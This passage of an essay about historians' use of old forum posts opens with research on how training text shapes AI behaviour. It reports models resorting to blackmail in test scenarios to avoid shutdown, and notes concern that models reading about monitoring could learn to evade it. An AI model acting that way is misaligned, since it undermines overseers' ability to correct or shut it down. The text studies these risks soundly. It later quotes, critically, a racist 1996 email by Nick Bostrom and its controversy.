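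Anthropic's researchers have blamed fiction more directly. Some of the company's earlier models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models relied on expectations from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction. The researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

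This is good evidence that stories can change what a model does, but weaker evidence about the cause of the blackmail, since the researchers added good stories without removing bad ones. Other training also worked very well. In a related test, a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas was far more efficient than a much larger set of scenarios resembling the test.

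The main counter-evidence comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026), which trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an imaginary shipping business. For some models, the documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of rules; for others, they described dispatchers who maximised profit. All the models were then trained to do the dispatcher's job on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the largest model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

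The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as much as before. Training documents can therefore still affect a model's answers after later training has changed its behaviour.

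That result weakens the hope of making AI safe with good stories, but it also suggests that a modest amount of later training could undo the harm from bad ones. The shipping business was deliberately artificial, and Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies.

These experiments show that text about AI can change how a model behaves, sometimes a great deal, but they don't show that posts from SL4 or LessWrong have done so. A direct test would train several models with and without those posts, keeping the rest of the data the same, and compare the results after full post-training. Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind whose 2025 essay helped inspire the work of Tice and colleagues, told Transformer for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

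### Keeping posts out of training data

The EA Forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* argues for caution about publishing threat models. It cites an Anthropic finding that models trained on descriptions of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) did more of it themselves. Others want to exclude safety research from training data because a model that has read about the methods for monitoring it may be better at evading them.

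People on the other side of the dispute want AI to help with safety research, and a model can't do that well if it hasn't been trained on any. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* suggests that forum comments could teach a model to judge and improve its own ideas, although finished posts reveal little about how researchers reached their ideas. A model trained without this material would also give policymakers worse advice about AI risk. Results from Tice and colleagues support this side, since adding good examples worked much better than removing the discussion.

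Authors who want to keep a post out of training data can include a canary string, a long code that marks the page for exclusion. Compliance is voluntary, and outsiders cannot reliably check it. The string also protects only the copies that contain it, so it doesn't cover passages quoted elsewhere. A historian's cleaning program can remove the string as boilerplate, and the published corpus would then make the text available to every developer without the author's request. Canary strings should therefore stay in the text, or at least in a separate field.

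One reader of the EA Forum post offered to look into a stronger measure, showing some posts only to logged-in users. That would stop many crawlers, including those of web archives, so historians would lose the snapshots, as with Reddit.

Consent is a separate question from whether the text does any harm. People who joined the Extropians list after October 1996 were warned that their posts would be public, but nobody asked them whether those posts could be used to train a model. Wetterau came closest to foreseeing this in 2000, when he described software that would imitate subscribers as a coming threat. LessWrong users now at least know that models are trained on the site, and some have asked for a tick box to mark a post for exclusion.

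Counting how often 2,000 people mentioned nanotechnology intrudes very little on any of them, but training a model to write like one of them intrudes much more, so a historian should ask that person first. If others only need to repeat a count, the historian can publish just the code and a list of message identifiers. They can then download the messages themselves, and the historian avoids republishing anything an author has since deleted.

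Forum text has begun to include writing by language models. LessWrong's format lets authors mark passages that a named model produced, so a program can exclude them when counting what people wrote. Model-written passages that an author didn't label would still be counted.

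## Using old posts in a present controversy

In August 1996, Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, sent an email to the Extropians list during an argument about whether it helps to offend people. Newspapers quoted the email 26 years later, when he was an Oxford professor and director of the Future of Humanity Institute.

### The email and the first replies

In *Offending People's Minds*, Musick (1996) recommended that Extropians present their ideas bluntly, to make people think, but without insulting anyone. Bostrom answered that he liked repugnant formulations as long as they were logically correct. As an example he wrote that black people are more stupid than white people, and said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He said that he meant average IQ, that he might be wrong about the facts, and that he didn't dislike black people. He thought most people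 would hear only hatred, and illustrated this with a sentence containing a racial slur. He concluded that such bluntness might appeal to the list but could be a poor strategy with outsiders.

Another subscriber, Sarah Marr, replied that nobody can be "uncompromisingly objective" while setting out to provoke disgust. She called "stupid" a highly emotive word and worried about damage to Extropianism as a whole. A week later, Eric Watt Forste told Bostrom he doubted that the benefits of talking this way outweighed the drawbacks. Both objected to Bostrom's wording, but neither disputed the claim itself in these messages.

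The exact date of Bostrom's message is slightly uncertain. Its header is dated 24 August, but the header of Marr's reply is dated 23 August, so either her clock was about a day slow or his was about a day fast. The later messages fit both explanations. A mailbox file with the times added by the mail servers would settle it.

### How the email became easy to find

The list had opened its archive a month before Bostrom wrote his email, so the email was public from the start, but lucifer.com blocked search engines. When Wei Dai mirrored the archive in 2012, he said he would submit the mirror to Google and asked whether anyone saw a reason not to.

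Even then, a search for "Nick Bostrom" might have missed the email. He signed it "Niklas Bostrom" and signed another message in the thread "Nicholas Bostrom" two days later. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about him, mentions that his surname also used to have an umlaut.

Other archives have deliberately kept search engines out. The organisation behind Wikipedia barred crawlers from several public mailing lists in November 2005, according to a comment quoted on Wikimedia Phabricator, where it tracks technical problems. People had complained that their own posts were the first Google result about them. Somebody later asked the organisation to admit the Internet Archive's crawler, since that reason didn't seem to apply to a backup. Admitting the Internet Archive but not search engines would be a sensible compromise for other old lists, because it preserves the messages without putting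 them at the top of a search for someone's name.

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* now lets anyone look up a subscriber by name and skim their messages in an afternoon, so search engines are no longer the main way old posts are exposed.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, found the email in 2022. (Longtermists give great weight to the effects of present actions on the far future.) In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes finding it by chance while working on articles about longtermism and eugenics. Bostrom says somebody had been "digging through the archives" for embarrassing material. Each account favors the person who gave it, and the two are hard to reconcile fully.

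Torres doesn't seem to have said which copy of the archive it was. This matters little for establishing the wording, since the known copies all appear to come from lucifer.com and Bostrom has accepted the text as his.

Torres wrote to everyone in the thread to check that the email was genuine, and one of them confirmed it. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, a longtime colleague of Bostrom's, who thought it was probably authentic and then apparently warned Bostrom.

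### The apology of January 2023

Bostrom reprinted the passage, including the slur, in *Apology for an Old Email* (9 January 2023) before anyone else could publish it. He called the email disgusting, said that it didn't represent his views "then or now", and apologised without reservation. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability. He left it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups.

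Sandberg linked to the apology on Twitter on 11 January, and press coverage soon followed. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* reported that Oxford was investigating and condemned the views Bostrom had expressed. On 13 January the Faculty of Philosophy rejected the views and the language, according to *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. Cherwell also interviewed two students. One, a black philosophy student, was frightened that someone who might have taught her could casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent.

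Bostrom also said in 2023 that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending the 1996 email. That claim needs checking, because he defends his position in the surviving thread. A second message from Marr quotes a reply Bostrom sent about 22 and a half hours after the email, in which he suggested that "stupid" might lose its emotional force if people used it as though it had none. On 26 August he wrote that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language". On 30 August he was still explaining what he had meant by the sentence about black people.

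He could still have apologised early for the slur, in another message or privately, and gone on defending the rest. Two EA Forum users argued over whether such a quick apology could have been sincere, but neither produced its text. A historian should look for that text before repeating the claim as fact.

### What EA Forum writers disagreed about

*Does EA understand how to apologize for things?* describes the email as universally condemned and says the real disagreement is about the apology. That is roughly right, though some commenters condemned only the wording and defended the claim about IQ.

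Critics of the apology thought Bostrom had worried more about a smear campaign than about the people he had insulted. They also noticed that he never plainly withdrew the claim about intelligence, and read the passage on genes as leaving that claim open. *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?* adds that factual accuracy is the wrong standard for an apology. Defenders replied that he shouldn't profess certainty on a question he hadn't studied. One black commenter thought slightly better of him for not pretending to hold more acceptable views.

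The most detailed defence was an anonymous comment under *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive*. The commenter called the email needlessly offensive but opposed professional sanctions, and argued that Bostrom's factual claim was mainstream among psychologists in 1996, citing a report from that year by a task force of American psychologists. The report did find a gap in average test scores, but the quoted passage also says that nobody knew the cause and that there was no direct support for a genetic one. The passage describes scores, so it does not defend the sentence Bostrom said he liked. Another commenter similarly argued that his stated taste for repugnant formulations rules out many of the kinder readings.

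The same anonymous writer found a flaw in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*. The statement opens with the principle that all people count equally, which could suggest that Bostrom had denied it. He had written something racist about intelligence but had also rejected the idea that black people deserved bad treatment. An organisation that condemns an old post has to describe it as accurately as a historian would.

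### Oxford's finding and the institute's closure

Bostrom later added part of Oxford's conclusion, dated 10 August 2023, to his apology. The investigators wrote that "we do not consider you to be a racist", that they didn't think he held racist views, and that they found the January apology sincere. This is compatible with the university's earlier condemnation, which concerned what he wrote in 1996. But Bostrom chose the passage, and it contains an ellipsis, so a historian should ask him or Oxford for the full letter.

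The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, eight months after the finding. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as its director until then, so he kept the post through the controversy, despite a call in March 2023 for him to step down. The order of events doesn't show that the email caused the closure. Showing that would require the faculty's minutes or letters giving its reasons. Any restrictions the faculty placed on the institute before January 2023 would need another explanation.

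### Comparing the quotations with the original

Four publications quoted the email, and each gave its readers a different selection. The table covers the main extract in each.

| Publication | His liking for repugnant formulations | His advice that bluntness may fail with outsiders | His praise for accustoming people to "the offensiveness of truth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Beast | Quoted | Left out | Left out |
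| Vice | Quoted | Paraphrased | Paraphrased |
| Cherwell | Quoted | Quoted | Quoted |
| Truthdig | Left out | Quoted | Left out |

Truthdig was the most hostile of the four, but its extract omitted two of the passages that count against Bostrom and included the advice that counts partly in his favour. The Daily Beast left out that advice, although it did mention that the thread was about offensive styles of communication. It also printed "I think it is true" where the original has "think it is true". The slip is harmless, but it shows why quotations should come from the archive, not a news report.

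Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* was more careful than Truthdig about a later text, Bostrom's 2002 paper. The paper listed "dysgenic pressures" among the risks to humanity's future, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children and so lower average intelligence. Both publications quote this, but Vice adds that Bostrom thought it might not happen, because the trend might not hold or because genetic engineering might let parents have more intelligent children. Truthdig's discussion of the passage omits this qualification.

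Torres had faced a similar complaint before. Avital Balwit, in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, accused Torres of quoting selectively. One of her examples was a sentence in which Bostrom distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a "mere" collapse of civilisation, but suggests that perhaps we should regard both as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres, in *A harmful idea*, replied that Balwit had got almost everything wrong, and pointed out that she worked at Bostrom's institute. Torres also reprinted her whole text with comments inserted, which is tedious to read, as Torres admitted, but lets readers judge whether a quotation is fair.

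### Two later cases

The blog item that called Roko's basilisk a "belief" from Yudkowsky's website, LessWrong, appeared after his 2025 book on AI. Most LessWrong readers had rejected the argument, so Roko's post is poor evidence of what people there believed, and even weaker evidence about a book written 15 years later.

The use of Greg Brockman's private journal in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026 is easier to defend, because the entry about making $1 billion bears directly on what he was thinking at the relevant time. But he was asking himself a question, so quoting the line as a plan changes its meaning.

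### Tests for using an old post fairly

Before using an old post in a present argument, a writer can check seven things:

1. **Full text.** Read the whole message, and report its conclusion as well as its worst line.
2. **Thread.** Find out what the author was answering and how people replied.
3. **Date.** Establish when the author wrote it, and judge the standards of the time from texts of that time.
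4. **Age and role.** Give both, as they were then and as they are now.
5. **Later statements.** Look as hard for retractions as for repetitions.
6. **Discovery.** Explain how the passage turned up and how much else the searcher read.
7. **Relevance.** State the present claim, and ask whether the post should change the mind of somebody who doubts it.

The third test helps with a dispute over the Bostrom email. Sandberg argued that the email had become much more offensive because the culture had changed. People who had been students in the 1990s replied on Twitter that it would have been just as shocking then. Those are memories, whereas Marr replied within days of the email, and her reply shows that it bothered someone even on a list that prized bluntness. But she objected to the word "stupid", so her reply doesn't show how subscribers felt about the slur.

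Later statements point in both directions. Torres cites the 2002 paper and a 2017 chapter in which Bostrom and Sandberg state that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated in many modern societies. One source they cite for this also discusses racial differences in test scores, but citing a paper for one finding doesn't commit an author to the others. Torres also quotes contrary evidence from a transhumanist FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, which rejects the "racialist and classist assumptions" of the old eugenics programmes.

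The test of discovery matters because prolific writers are more exposed. If each message has a probability $p$ of containing something that would look terrible decades later, the chance of finding at least one such message among $n$ is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, someone who wrote 50 messages has about a 5% chance of having such a message in the archive, and someone who wrote 2,000 has about an 86% chance, though the second person's character may be no worse. A searcher who reports only the worst message hides this difference, and could correct for it by also reading a random sample of the same person's posts.

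### Whether people should search for such posts at all

The argument for using old posts is strongest when the author has become influential and the post concerns the subject they influence. Bostrom wrote for years about genetic enhancement and which futures humanity should want. Students at his university, and people deciding whether to fund or follow him, had good reason to care how he thought about race. Torres accepted that a single statement shouldn't define a career, and said the email had originally been only background to an article about Bostrom's later writing. A rule against using old posts would also mostly protect the powerful, since few people search the archives for anyone else's posts.

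*Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive* argues that hostile searchers look for the worst thing a person has ever said, and that this harms autistic people most because they may find it harder to foresee what will offend. Another EA Forum writer thought that whoever spread Bostrom's 1996 email in 2023 had upset far more people than Bostrom did by sending it. That complaint applies partly to Bostrom himself, who published the email with the slur intact. He thought the mailing list's old messages would best have been "buried and forgotten", because the good ideas had since appeared elsewhere in better form. Historians can't accept that, because the later versions leave out who thought of the ideas first and who objected.

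The more serious objection is that searching old posts for use in a controversy leaves future historians with less evidence. People already move their drafts to private documents because they fear screenshots, and each widely publicised search gives them another reason to do so. Historians then lose the unguarded remarks that show how ideas developed, including those that would embarrass important people.

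Applying the tests strictly would reduce that harm while still allowing criticism of influential people. The 1996 email is strong evidence that Bostrom was willing to make a racist claim to a public list at 23, and the thread shows that he defended it for days. The email is weaker evidence of his views in 2023. The apology is a better source for those, including in what it omits. The email has no bearing on whether his arguments about superintelligent AI are sound.
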